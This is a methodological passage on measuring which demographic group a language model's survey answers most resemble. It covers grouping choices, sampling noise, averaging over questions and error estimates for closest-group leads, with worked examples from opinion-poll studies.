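A researcher has to define categories such as "graduates" and "people on low incomes" before calculating any score. The researcher can divide the same respondents into three income groups or five, and can treat political independents as a separate group or count them with the party they lean towards. Regrouping people can change which group is closest to the model, even though their answers and the model's stay the same.

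### Merging groups

When a researcher merges two groups, the answer distribution of the merged group is the average of the two originals, weighted by their sizes. Its distance from a model can't exceed the weighted average of the two original distances:

d(m, A and B merged) ≤ w(A) × d(m, A) + w(B) × d(m, B)

Here w(A) and w(B) are the shares of the merged group that come from A and B. The sand piles described earlier help explain why this holds. Suppose we divide the model's sand into two portions in proportion to w(A) and w(B), then shape the first like A's distribution and the second like B's. Together they form the merged distribution, and the total work equals the right-hand side. Less work may be enough, because sand moving left in one portion can cancel sand moving right in the other.

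Suppose a model splits its answers 50/50 on a yes/no question. Two groups of equal size answer 90/10 and 10/90, and a rival group answers 60/40:

| Group | Share answering yes | Distance from the model | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B | 10% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Rival | 60% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| A and B merged | 50% | 0 | 1.00 |

When groups A and B are counted separately, neither is close to the model, and another group is closest by a wide margin. Merging A and B produces a group that matches the model exactly.

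Merging can also move a group out of first place. If the model answers 50/50, group A answers 90/10 and group B answers 70/30, both groups differ from the model in the same direction, so merging them doesn't cancel their differences. On its own, B is 0.20 from the model, closer than a third group that answers 75/25 and is 0.25 away. The merged group answers 80/20 and is 0.30 away, so the third group becomes the closest.

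The merged distance is also exactly the weighted average of the separate groups' distances when a model puts all its probability on one option, because all the probability then moves from the same place and no differences cancel. Since text-davinci-003 is nearly certain of its answer on most items, the effect of a coarser ideology scale on its scores can be estimated. A group that merged liberals (0.721) with the very liberal (0.711) would score between those two figures and stay ahead of moderates (0.705). For a model with more spread-out answers, such as ada, the published scores give an approximate minimum for a merged group's score but no maximum. Finding the actual score requires the respondents' answers.

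*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of research on representing human disagreement, gives a related example. Two equally sized groups choose option A 80% and 20% of the time, and a model asked to answer for each group swaps the two rates. Its answers for each group are off by 0.6, but its combined answers match the combined population exactly. In this example, combining the groups cancels the model's errors, whereas with default answers the model gives only one set of answers and combining the groups cancels the differences between people.

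The inequality holds for the Wasserstein distance and for total variation, but not for the Jensen–Shannon distance used in GlobalOpinionQA. Suppose a model and everyone in A always answer yes, while everyone in B answers no. With base-2 logarithms, the model's Jensen–Shannon distance is 0 from A and 1 from B, which averages 0.50 if the groups are of equal size. Its distance from the merged group is 0.56, slightly more than that average.

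### Two ways of dividing the same respondents

Santurkar and colleagues divided respondents into 60 groups based on 12 traits, including five levels of ideology, six levels of education and 12 religious categories. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) divided the same respondents into 13 groups based on five traits. They trained small open models to answer like each group and tested whether this also made the models more likely to agree with users. This required groups large enough to have a stable most common answer.

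The political groups are Democrats and Republicans, each including independents who lean toward that party. People who lean toward neither party are excluded. Six education levels are merged into three, as are five income bands. Divorced, separated and widowed people form one group. There are no groups based on age, race, religion, religious attendance, region, citizenship or ideology.

The two schemes allow different conclusions about the same model:

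| Statement about a model | 60 groups | 13 groups |
|---|---|---|
| It is closest to moderates | Possible | Impossible: no ideology groups |
| It is closest to independents | Possible | Impossible: independents join a party or drop out |
| It is closer to Democrats and their leaners than to Republicans and theirs | Impossible: all independents are in one group | Possible |
| It matches people aged 65 and over poorly | Possible | Impossible: no age groups |
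| It matches widowed people poorly | Possible | Impossible: they share a group with the divorced and separated |
| It is closest to people earning $100,000 or more | Possible | Impossible: the top band starts at $75,000 |
| It is closest to Democratic graduates | Impossible | Impossible |

Leaving the closest group out of a comparison makes the next closest group rank first. In OpinionQA's results by party, people who described themselves as "something else" were closest to eight of the nine models, and Democrats were closest to the ninth, text-davinci-003. If the comparison had included only Republicans and Democrats, Republicans would have ranked first for ada, j1-grande and text-ada-001, and Democrats for the other six. For ada, Republicans would have led Democrats by 0.001, although both parties were at least 0.027 behind the "something else" group.

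That calculation drops two categories, whereas Zhao and colleagues count people who lean toward a party as members of it. This changes each party's answer distribution, and OpinionQA's published scores don't show by how much.

Zhao and colleagues also tested their four models before any training, using conversational versions of 265 survey questions. They measured how often a model's preferred answer was also a group's most common answer. On average, the models matched Democrats more often than Republicans and men more often than women, while the income and marital groups were nearly tied. The political result agrees with the leftward lean found in many other studies, but it can't show whether the models would have matched people with no political lean even more often.

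### Traits that go together

People's education is related to their age, income and party, so a model may appear close to graduates because of the party graduates tend to support.

Suppose 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans answer yes to a question, whatever their education, and a model always answers yes. If 60% of graduates and 45% of non-graduates are Democrats, and the rest are Republicans, then 60% of graduates answer yes, compared with 52.5% of non-graduates. The model is 7.5 percentage points closer to graduates, although education makes no difference within either party.

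The direct check is to compare graduates with non-graduates among Democrats, and then again among Republicans. In this example both leads are zero. A researcher who wants a single figure can give the two education groups the same party mix:

adjusted answers of graduates = Σ v(p) × answers of graduates in party p

The weights v(p) add up to one and are the same for graduates and non-graduates. If each party has a weight of one half, 55% of each group answers yes, so the graduates' lead disappears. The researcher should adjust the answer distributions before calculating closeness, because averaging the separate closeness scores can give a different result, for the same reason that merging can.

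The model can even be closer to one group overall but closer to the other within each party. Suppose graduates are two percentage points less likely to answer yes than non-graduates in the same party, so 78% of Democratic graduates and 28% of Republican graduates answer yes. The model is then 0.02 closer to non-graduates in both parties. But 58% of all graduates answer yes, so the model is 0.055 closer to graduates overall.

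Adjusting for party tests whether education is connected with the model's answers apart from party. The description "closest to graduates" can still be true whatever the test shows. If education influences which party people support, holding party constant also removes part of education's effect.

In the 2023 rankings, text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals by ideology, the highest earners by income, postgraduates by education and agnostics by religion. These could be four separate resemblances, or largely the same one appearing in four traits. Scores for groups defined by a single trait can't show which.

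The human answers needed to separate party from education exist. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) went back to the individual responses from the same 15 American Trends Panel polls. They calculated the answers of intersectional groups, which are defined by two or three traits together, such as party and education, wherever at least 20 people had answered a question. They used these distributions to judge persona prompting, but a researcher could also compare a model's default answers with those of Democratic graduates, Democratic non-graduates and so on.

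Their human data also give a hint about how far traits overlap. For each pair of traits, they described the group's difference from the general public as a weighted sum of the differences associated with each trait:

difference of AB ≈ α × (difference of A) + β × (difference of B)

In the first graduate example, party would have a weight of 1 and education a weight of 0, because education adds nothing once party is known. In the real data, the median weight was 0.95 for both traits, which suggests that most traits contribute something of their own. But a median over many combinations doesn't rule out a large overlap between education and party.

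### Splitting groups

Splitting a group is the reverse of merging, so the same inequality applies. On any item, at least one part must be at least as far from the model as the whole group. No part has to be closer, and in the 50/50 example both parts are much farther away. Finer groups therefore tend to score lower on average, though the highest score may rise.

A broad group can hide differences between the smaller groups within it. Pollsters often combine atheists, agnostics and people whose religion is "nothing in particular" into one "no religion" group. OpinionQA separates them, and ada scored 0.824 with people who answered "nothing in particular", the highest figure for any religious category, but only 0.794 with agnostics and 0.784 with atheists. Combining the three would have put one of ada's best matches in the same group as one of its worst.

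Rennard and Xypolopoulos used many more groups, with 31 single-trait profiles, 405 pairs and 1,355 triples. These are all the combinations their categories allow, except that the triples leave out education. After correcting for sampling noise, they found that the average squared difference between a group's answers and the public's was 0.0082 for groups defined by one trait, 0.0147 for two and 0.0204 for three. Intersectional groups are therefore more distinctive, so a model's distance can vary more from one group to another.

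They mainly studied whether language models can imitate such groups. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and three small open models (Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). For each profile and question, they asked the model to distribute 1,000 hypothetical people with that profile across the answer options.

A model makes one characteristic error when answering for Black respondents and another when answering for Republicans. The test compares these errors with the model's error when answering for Black Republicans. If the model uses both traits, that error should resemble the sum of the other two. If it uses only one trait, the error should resemble the error for that trait alone.

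A single trait was the better explanation in 75–82% of cases, depending on the model. However, noise sometimes makes a single trait fit better even when a model uses both. In simulations based on GPT-4o-mini's own errors, a single trait fit better 40% of the time when the model combined both traits perfectly, and 84% of the time when it used only one. GPT-4o-mini's actual figure was 78%, much closer to the simulated result for using one trait.

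With three traits, the sum of all three errors was the best explanation in only 8–10% of cases, compared with 67% for a simulated model that combined the traits perfectly. The models behaved as if a person had one or two traits. Telling two of the models to combine both traits or to reason step by step didn't help. The models also tended to drop race and religion, although these traits had the strongest connection with real people's answers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave similar results for pairs, but on only two of the 15 polls.

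These results all come from persona prompting, so they don't show which intersectional group is closest to a model's default answers, or that those answers reflect one or two traits. They do rule out using a model to enlarge a small reference group. If a researcher had only 30 Black Republicans and had a model simulate 1,000 more, the simulated answers would probably resemble those the model gives for Republicans in general or for Black people in general, so the default answers would be compared with the wrong group.

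### Small groups and chance winners

Small groups also have noisier answers. This noise comes from the human sample, so it affects default measurements as much as persona studies. To estimate the noise, Rennard and Xypolopoulos repeatedly split each group's respondents at random into two halves and measured the total variation distance between the halves' answers. Because both halves come from the same group, any distance between them is due to chance. The average distance was 0.079 for groups defined by one trait, 0.120 for two and 0.147 for three.

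They also give a formula for how far a perfect match would appear to be from a group of n respondents on one question:

expected distance ≈ ½ × √(2 / (πn)) × Σ √( p(i) × (1 − p(i)) )

Here p(i) is the true share of the group that chooses option i. If a group is evenly divided among four options, a model whose answers match the true shares exactly will still be a total variation distance of about 0.15 from a sample of 20 people and 0.07 from a sample of 100. The normalised Wasserstein distance is never larger than total variation, so the effect on a closeness score is at most this large. Averaging over many items reduces random variation, but a small sample still tends to make the group look farther from the model than it is.

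Sampling noise can make it falsely appear that models match rare groups worst. GPT-4o-mini's persona answers for Republican atheists had an average error of 0.277, of which Rennard and Xypolopoulos attribute 0.099 to sampling noise. The remaining 0.178 was below the average for more typical profiles.

The same tendency may have affected some of the 2023 default scores. Noise adds the most distance when a model's answers are close to the group's, and none on average when the model is certain of one option, as text-davinci-003 nearly always is. Orthodox Christians, a small group in American polls, scored 0.035 below Protestants with davinci but only 0.002 below with text-davinci-003. Noise would produce this pattern, but real differences of opinion could too.

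Noise also helps small groups to come first by accident, especially when there are many of them. Suppose a model always answers yes to 100 yes/no questions and its true closeness to every group is exactly 0.700. Each sample will score a little higher or lower than that. If the samples are independent and each person's answers are unrelated across questions, the highest score will on average be:

| Number of groups | 20 respondents in each | 100 respondents in each |
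|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.712 | 0.705 |
| 31 | 0.721 | 0.709 |
| 405 | 0.730 | 0.714 |
| 1,355 | 0.734 | 0.715 |

No group is actually closest to the model, but with 405 groups of 20 respondents each, the one that ranks closest appears 0.030 closer than it is. That error is about three times the margin by which text-davinci-003 is closer to liberals than to the very liberal.

Real data depart from these assumptions in ways that can make a chance winner's advantage larger or smaller. People's answers to related questions tend to be correlated, which increases the noise. Survey weights also increase it. Rennard and Xypolopoulos estimate that Pew's weights leave a group with about as much information as an unweighted sample half its size. But intersectional groups share members (a Black Republican is in both the Black and the Republican group), so their scores tend to rise and fall together, which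 reduces a chance winner's advantage. Small groups are more likely than large ones to land at either end of the ranking. The same noise limits how reliably a study can rank the groups.

One remedy is to estimate a small group's answers partly from larger groups that share its traits. Multilevel regression and post-stratification, an established polling method, does this with a statistical model that relies more on the larger groups when the small group has few respondents. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that a much simpler rule worked well for groups defined by two traits: add the answers of the two single-trait groups and subtract those of the public. When they used different people to make and test the estimate, its average error was 0.106, below the 0.134 difference between two halves of the same groups.

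This borrowing depends on traits combining much as they do in the larger groups, so it can hide a small group whose opinions differ from those of both parent groups. Wu and Bodhwani recommend stating the assumptions behind any pooling, reporting how many people are in each group, and comparing coarse and fine groupings on the same questions.

### People who fit none of the groups

A minimum group size reduces noise but excludes small groups from the ranking. A minimum of 20 respondents is 0.8% of the smallest of the 15 polls (2,524 respondents) and 0.2% of the largest (10,221). A combination of traits can therefore meet the minimum in one poll but not in another, so different groups may be scored on different questions. Rennard and Xypolopoulos put the number of Black Republicans in a single large poll at roughly 30. If these respondents were split evenly by sex, each group would have about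 15 people and fall below the minimum.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their 13 groups leave out people with no party lean and anyone outside the two sex categories that Pew offers. They also leave respondents out of the groups for any trait they didn't report, so someone who won't state an income can count as a Democrat but not towards any income group. If people who won't state their income have distinctive opinions, no income group will reflect those opinions.

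Folding small groups into "other" keeps their members in the data, but the category's score is hard to interpret. "Something else" was the closest party category for eight of the nine OpinionQA models, while "other" was the most distant race category for all nine. People in such a category may have little in common except that they didn't choose any of the listed answers. If they disagree with one another, their combined answers will be evenly spread, which can make the category look close to a model that no one in it resembles.

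## What an average over questions hides

Averaging over people can make a group look close to a model that none of its members resembles. Averaging over questions can mislead in a similar way, because the group with the best average may lose to another group on most of the questions. Here are a model and two invented groups on three yes/no items:

| | Model, yes | A, yes | B, yes | A's distance | B's distance |
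|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 70% | 75% | 55% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Item 2 | 40% | 45% | 55% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Item 3 | 60% | 10% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Average | | | | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Group B is closest to the model on average, with a score of 0.85 against 0.80 for group A, but A is closer on two of the three items. B ranks first only because A is so far from the model on item 3.

Larger pools of questions allow more lopsided cases. If A were 0.01 closer to the model than B on 1,400 of OpinionQA's 1,498 items, and B were 0.15 closer than A on the other 98, A's advantages would add up to 14.0 and B's to 14.7. B's average would be higher by 0.0005, even though A was closer on 93% of the items.

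With three or more groups, the closest group may not come first on a single item:

| | Model, yes | Liberals, yes | Moderates, yes | Conservatives, yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 70% | 80% | 55% | 30% |
| Item 2 | 70% | 30% | 55% | 80% |

Liberals are closest to the model on item 1 and conservatives on item 2, each at a distance of 0.10. Moderates are 0.15 away on both items, so their average distance is the smallest, compared with 0.25 for each of the other two groups. All four base models in the 2023 study were closest to moderates. That could mean their answers were in the middle on every question, or that they leaned towards liberals on some questions and conservatives on others.

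The average is the right figure for estimating how far a model is likely to be from a group on a question drawn at random from the pool. It can't support a claim that the model "usually" sides with a group, which depends on how many questions place the model closer to that group. The two measures can differ considerably. GPT-4o-mini's lean towards women, for example, was tiny on average but amounted to a 28-point margin when counted by question.

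### Machine bias

Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, argue that a model has no steady closest group. They used survey questionnaires to test whether language models can stand in for human respondents, and concluded that, so far, models can't replace people in research on opinions and attitudes. The models' answers on each topic were strongly biased and varied little, and the bias changed at random from one topic to the next. An earlier version of *Machine Bias* describes this in terms of "social space", the sociologists' term for the range of positions that different kinds of people occupy. The answers to any one question cover only a small region of that space, and the region changes from one question to the next.

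Boelaert and colleagues offer this as an alternative to two existing views. Supporters of synthetic respondents hold that models can represent the population, and many critics hold that models have a social bias. Boelaert and colleagues think the critics are right to be wary, but probably for the wrong reason. The following predictions for default answers are inferred from these three accounts:

| Account | Answers to one item | Closest group from item to item | Leads as the pool grows |
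|---|---|---|---|
| Representative answers | Spread out much as the public's are | Whichever group is nearest the public on that item | Groups with typical opinions stay slightly ahead |
| Steady social bias | Near those of one group | The same group, or a similar one, on most items | That group's lead settles at a stable value |
| Machine bias | Bunched in one place | Changes without a pattern | Shrink towards zero |

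In the last cell, a small lead could remain even if a model's answers were unrelated to anyone's opinions, because arbitrary but confident answers tend to be closer to groups whose answers lie in the middle of the scale.

The steady and random parts can also occur together. If A's lead over B on item q is L(q), we can write

L(q) = b + e(q)

where b is the model's steady lean towards A, and e(q) is a departure that differs between items and averages zero. A steady social bias means that b is large compared with the usual size of e. In a pure case of machine bias, b is zero and all the variation comes from e.

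If e has a standard deviation of 0.10 and varies independently from item to item, its average over 1,498 items has a standard deviation of 0.10 / √1,498, or about 0.003. In that case, e alone could easily produce text-davinci-002's lead of 0.004 for liberals over moderates by chance, but not text-davinci-003's lead of 0.039 for Democrats over Republicans.

The result is quite different if e is the same for every item in a topic, which is closer to the published description of a bias that varies between topics. With 23 equally large topics, the standard deviation of the average is then 0.10 / √23, or 0.021, so even a lead of 0.039 is less than two standard deviations from zero. Adding more questions on the same topics wouldn't reduce this standard deviation, because they would have the same 23 values of e.

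A purely random bias doesn't fit the political evidence, though. Models leaned left on questionnaires, parliamentary motions and writing tasks from several countries, whereas independent random biases would have leaned right about half the time. There is good evidence that the bias has both a steady part and a random part. Motoki and colleagues (2025) found that the political leanings in ChatGPT's text and images varied in degree and direction with the theme. For traits such as income and education, where some of the 2023 leads were only a few thousandths, machine bias remains a plausible explanation of which group came first.

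### Opposed positions that cancel

A model can land in the political centre by giving balanced answers or by taking the left's side on some questions and the right's side on others. Its average position is the same in both cases, but its closeness scores are not. Suppose liberals split 80–20 in favour of the liberal answer to every question, conservatives split 80–20 against it, and moderates split evenly:

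| Model | Closeness to liberals | Closeness to moderates | Closeness to conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits 50–50 on every question | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Fully liberal on half the questions, fully conservative on the rest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Distances are never negative, so the second model's errors don't cancel across questions, and it scores poorly with all three groups. The lead of liberals over conservatives can be positive or negative, so it can cancel, and it averages zero for both models. Readers can't tell the two models apart from a report that gives only the lead.

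Aldahoul and colleagues placed 43 models on the same political scale as American voters. The first version of their study covered 31 models and described them in its title as "often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent". They concluded that the models' partisan preference seemed small because their extreme views on different topics offset each other, as is common among moderate voters. The results from the larger set of models support this conclusion much less, at least on survey questions.

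To measure inconsistency, Aldahoul and colleagues coded each conservative answer to the 46 policy items as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance of a respondent's 46 answers. Since every squared answer equals 1, the formula reduces to

variance = 1 − (average answer)²

The variance is therefore 0 for someone who always takes the same side and 1 for someone who splits evenly. A variance of 0.60 implies an average of 0.63 in one direction, or about 82% of answers on one side. The same conversion gives approximate splits for the other published figures:

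| Respondents | Variance | Approximate split |
|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 0.79 | 73–27 |
| Strong partisans, average | 0.61 | 81–19 |
| Models on the survey, average | 0.60 | 82–18 |
| Models on bills in Congress, median | 0.66 | 79–21 |
| Models on Supreme Court cases, median | 0.99 | 55–45 |

On the survey, the models were about as consistent as strong partisans and more consistent than the median voter. Every model fell on the Democratic side overall, so their overall position wasn't mild either. When Aldahoul and colleagues compared the models with strong partisans on each of eight issues, roughly half of the models' positions were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and only about 3% were to the right of the average strong Republican. If strong opposing views had been cancelling out on a large scale, these two shares would have been much closer.

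Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing, while GPT-4o was near or to the left of strong Democrats on nearly every issue. Across the whole set, most models were to the left of strong Democrats on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare, but between strong Democrats and strong Republicans on guns, immigration and taxes.

The cancelling of liberal and conservative answers matters more for the central position of the base models. In an exploratory comparison, Aldahoul and colleagues found that the three base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers and were at least as inconsistent as the median voter. Their tuned versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. Tuning therefore seems to have made the answers more uniform in direction as well as more liberal.

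The figures for bills and court cases come from role prompts, in which the model pretended to be a member of the House of Representatives or a Supreme Court judge. They are also based on a slightly different measure, how often a model switched between the two parties' majority positions. Aldahoul and colleagues describe the models as split about evenly on most of this material. That fits the court cases, but a variance of 0.66 on bills implies a fairly clear preference for one party's position. The researchers suggest that the votes scatter because the text of a bill or case rarely makes its political direction obvious. If so, the mixed votes are weak evidence that a model holds opposed political positions.

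The clearest example of cancelling comes from ordinary conversations. Aldahoul and colleagues took 1,019 political conversations that people had held with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and put the users' questions to five newer models without any role. Three other language models judged whether each reply was conservative, neutral or liberal, and at least two had to agree. In the 883 conversations with valid judgements from all three, Grok 4.1 Fast had nearly the same net lean as the original replies:

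| | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Liberal minus conservative, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT replies | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | 6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | 7.1 |

Grok took a side in about a third of its replies, and the GPT models did so in about a fifth. Grok leaned conservative on war and surveillance, and liberal on criminal justice and economic systems. The judges classed 59.4% of Grok's replies to 66 requests for alternate histories about the Nazis as conservative. Those replies, about 39 in all, make up roughly a third of its conservative replies. The judges agreed with each other only moderately (average Cohen's kappa of 0.38), so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

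### Disagreement inside a question

Even the score for a single question rests on an average, since a group's answer distribution combines people who disagree. Text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99% of its probability to one option, while people in every group were divided. Santurkar and colleagues therefore asked whether the model's answers reflected different views from these groups' or just the groups' most common answers.

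Santurkar and colleagues used temperature scaling, which raises each option's share to the same power and rescales the results to add up to one. This sharpens the distribution by exaggerating the lead of the most popular option. With a power of five, a 60/25/10/5 split becomes roughly 98.7/1.2/0/0. A model that puts all its probability on the first option has a closeness of 0.80 to the original distribution and 0.996 to the sharpened one. They compared the models with both the real and the sharpened answers of political groups on contentious topics.

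Unlike the other models, text-davinci-003 converged on the most common answers of liberals and moderates and did not reflect the disagreement within those groups. Santurkar and colleagues note that an analysis based only on the most common answers would have found the model highly representative of Democrats, although the model's answers left out Democrats who disagreed with their party's majority.

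This also affects comparisons between groups. Suppose 90% of group P and 55% of group Q say yes to every question:

| Model | Matches the majority of | Closeness to P | Closeness to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | Both groups | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Yes with a probability of 55% | Both groups | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Both models favour the same answer on every item, but one is closest to P and the other to Q. The certain model's lead of 0.35 for P depends entirely on how united P is. Such a model shares the views of most of P's members and most of Q's.

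The same caution applies to newer models that nearly always give one answer, as GPT-6-sol did on most of the Korean policy questions.

### How a group's answers go together

A model could match a group's split on every item and still give combinations of answers that nobody in the group holds. In the following example, half of each group supports policy 1 and half supports policy 2:

| | Both policies | Only policy 1 | Only policy 2 | Neither |
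|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group P | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Group Q | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Model answering each item separately | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Everyone in P supports both policies or opposes both, while everyone in Q supports exactly one. The model and both groups split 50–50 on each item, so the model's closeness to each group is a perfect 1.00. But half of the model's pairs of answers don't occur in P, and the other half don't occur in Q. A closeness score that compares one item at a time can't detect this, however many items it includes.

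Williams and colleagues looked for a related failure in models steered towards particular groups. They started with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and compared persona prompting with OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the same model fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of different groups. The ten groups included women, Germans, conservatives and older people. The models answered each of the 193 World Values Survey items 500 times for every group.

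Item by item, OpinionGPT came closer than the unsteered model to the human answers of all ten groups, and closer than persona prompting for eight of them. Persona prompting also reduced the variety of the answers, often by collapsing them onto one option. For many groups, OpinionGPT had the opposite fault of giving more varied answers than people did.

Williams and colleagues then tested whether the answers went together as they do among people. For each pair of ordered items, they calculated the correlation between the ten groups' average answers. A positive correlation means that groups with higher averages on one item tend to have higher averages on the other. The 175 ordered items form 15,225 pairs, so this produces a long list of correlations for the human data and another for each steering method. The table shows how well each list matches the human one, first by its pattern and then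 by its typical error (the root mean square difference between the correlations):

| Source of the answers | Correlation with the human list | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Human averages shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| Two random halves of the human sample | 0.999 | 0.006 |

Both methods reproduced the pattern barely better than shuffled data did. Two halves of the human sample agreed almost perfectly, so sampling noise in the survey can't explain the failure. Persona prompting reproduced the pattern better than OpinionGPT, the reverse of their order in the item-by-item comparison, but OpinionGPT had the smaller typical error. When Williams and colleagues first averaged the questions within each of 12 topics, persona prompting did better on both measures, with a correlation of 0.240 compared with −0.018 for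 OpinionGPT.

These correlations are across groups and may differ from the correlations among people within any one group. For example, countries where more people attend religious services might also have more support for a strong leader, even if the two were unrelated among the residents of each country. The study shows that a better match on separate items doesn't guarantee the right correlations across groups, but it doesn't test whether a model reproduces how views are related among individuals within a group, such as conservatives.

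The method also can't assess default answers, because an unsteered model has only one average per item and nothing to correlate across groups. To study individual answers, Williams and colleagues suggest having a model complete the whole questionnaire, with each answer depending on the earlier ones. Repeating this many times would give complete sets of answers to compare with those of real respondents. OpinionQA scores don't allow this comparison because each question is asked separately.

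### Why averaging is still useful

Researchers average over questions because a single word in a question, the order of its options or a small sample of respondents can change that question's result by more than the lead they are trying to measure. If these effects differ in direction, they largely cancel in the average, and the steady lean b remains.

A real lean can be nearly invisible in the individual items. Suppose the departures e(q) are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10, as before. The table shows how often group A would be closer than group B for three steady leans, which equal leads from the 2023 study, and how many items it takes for the lean to reach two standard errors:

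| Steady lean towards A | Items on which A is closer | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 52% | 2,500 |
| 0.010 | 54% | 400 |
| 0.039 | 65% | 27 |

Even with the largest of these leans, A loses about a third of the items, but it can still be closer on average. With the smallest lean, A and B win about the same number of items, and OpinionQA's whole pool is too small to establish which is closer.

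Counting wins also takes about 57% more items than averaging to detect a weak lean, under the same assumptions, because it ignores the size of each win. Averaging loses this advantage when a few items have extreme differences, as in the three-item example, where one large distance decided the result.

Averaging over questions cancels out errors to the extent that the errors are unrelated. If questions on the same topic share errors, the number of topics matters more than the number of questions. If an error favours the same group throughout, averaging does not remove it. For example, a model that habitually picks the first option will look closer to whichever group picks the first option more often, and adding a thousand questions with the options in a similar order would only make that result look more certain.

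## How to test whether a closest-group result holds up

A closest-group result needs several kinds of check because averaging over questions can't remove every kind of error. It makes sense to start with the easiest check, which uses only the question-by-question distances behind the score, since a lead that fails it needs no further testing.

### The error of the lead

*New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates a model's accuracy on a fixed list of test questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The two need different error estimates, because two models can differ clearly on the list but not on the wider set. The same applies to one group's lead over another in closeness to a model. If a claim covers only OpinionQA's 1,498 questions, the choice of questions adds no error, though the sampling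 of human respondents still does. Most claims describe a model's opinions in general, so the questions are a sample, and their choice adds error too.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. He uses this to compare two models on the same questions, but the formula works equally well for one model and two groups. Let L(q) be the amount by which the model is closer to A than to B on item q, and let s be the standard deviation of these differences over n items. Then

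standard error of the lead = s / √n

In the earlier 100-item example, s is about 0.045, so the lead of 0.004 has a standard error of about 0.0045. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) classes a difference of one standard error as very weak evidence, and this lead is smaller than that. The lead would need about 500 similar items to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold.

The calculation has to use the item-by-item differences between the two groups, not their separate scores. Suppose each group's closeness varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.15, mostly because the model matches everyone well on some items and badly on others. Each score then has a standard error of 0.015. If the two scores are treated as unrelated, the standard error of their difference comes out at 0.021, nearly five times the correct figure. Error bars around each group's score can therefore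 overlap heavily even when the lead is well established.

The formula also assumes that items are independent, and items on the same topic usually aren't. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds up the departures from the average within each topic before squaring them:

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √( Σ over topics [ Σ over the topic's items (L(q) − lead) ]² )

If the 100 items form ten topics of ten, the standard error depends on how the 20 separating items are spread across the topics. If two topics have six items each that favour A, and two others have four each that favour B, the standard error rises from 0.0045 to 0.010. The gap between A and B would then need roughly 2,500 items on 250 topics to reach two standard errors. In Miller's data, clustering tripled the error on a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on another.

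A researcher can get a more direct answer by resampling topics. With OpinionQA, this means drawing 23 times at random from its 23 topics, with repeats allowed, keeping every item in the topics drawn and recalculating all the groups' scores. Doing this several thousand times shows how often each group comes first. Miller considers resampling unnecessary for an ordinary average, but the identity of the closest group isn't an average, and there is no simple formula for its uncertainty. The results are still rough with so few topics, especially when one of them has 13% of the items. Items that belong to several topics also need to be assigned to one main topic, or the draws will count the same item under more than one topic.

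*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired and clustered calculations to more than two models. A test of this kind, applied to groups, can show that some groups' scores differ, but not which group is first. The lead over the runner-up therefore still needs its own error estimate.

Studies that collect answers as text also have to account for the model's randomness. Miller recommends asking each question several times, and this matters more for closeness scores than for ordinary test scores. Suppose a model and a group both answer yes 60% of the time. Their true distance is zero, but the measured distance averages 0.48 with one answer from the model, 0.12 with ten and 0.04 with a hundred. The distortion is largest for the groups the model matches best, so collecting too few answers can hide a group's real lead. Lowering the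 model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, doesn't help, because it makes the model look more certain than it is.

### Whether the lead survives a change of prompt

The standard error of the lead does not include any effect of the prompt. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) measured this effect for 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine small open models. It used ten questions from the Integrated Values Survey, which merges the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. Researchers use these ten questions to place countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map, whose axes run from survival to self-expression values and from traditional to secular values.

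The prompts told each model to answer as an ordinary human being, without naming a country or group. Nguyen and Ahmad wrote ten versions, such as "an average person" and "a typical individual", in each of three tones: neutral, friendly and combative. They also repeated one prompt ten times to measure randomness between runs. For each model and question, they then calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over runs + spread over prompts) / spread between models

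Each spread is a standard deviation. For example, GPT-4o-mini's answers on national pride, on a scale from 1 to 4, had a spread of 0.32 across runs and 0.51 across prompts. The models' average answers had a spread of 0.70, so the ratio is (0.32 + 0.51) / 0.70, or about 1.2. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences between models.

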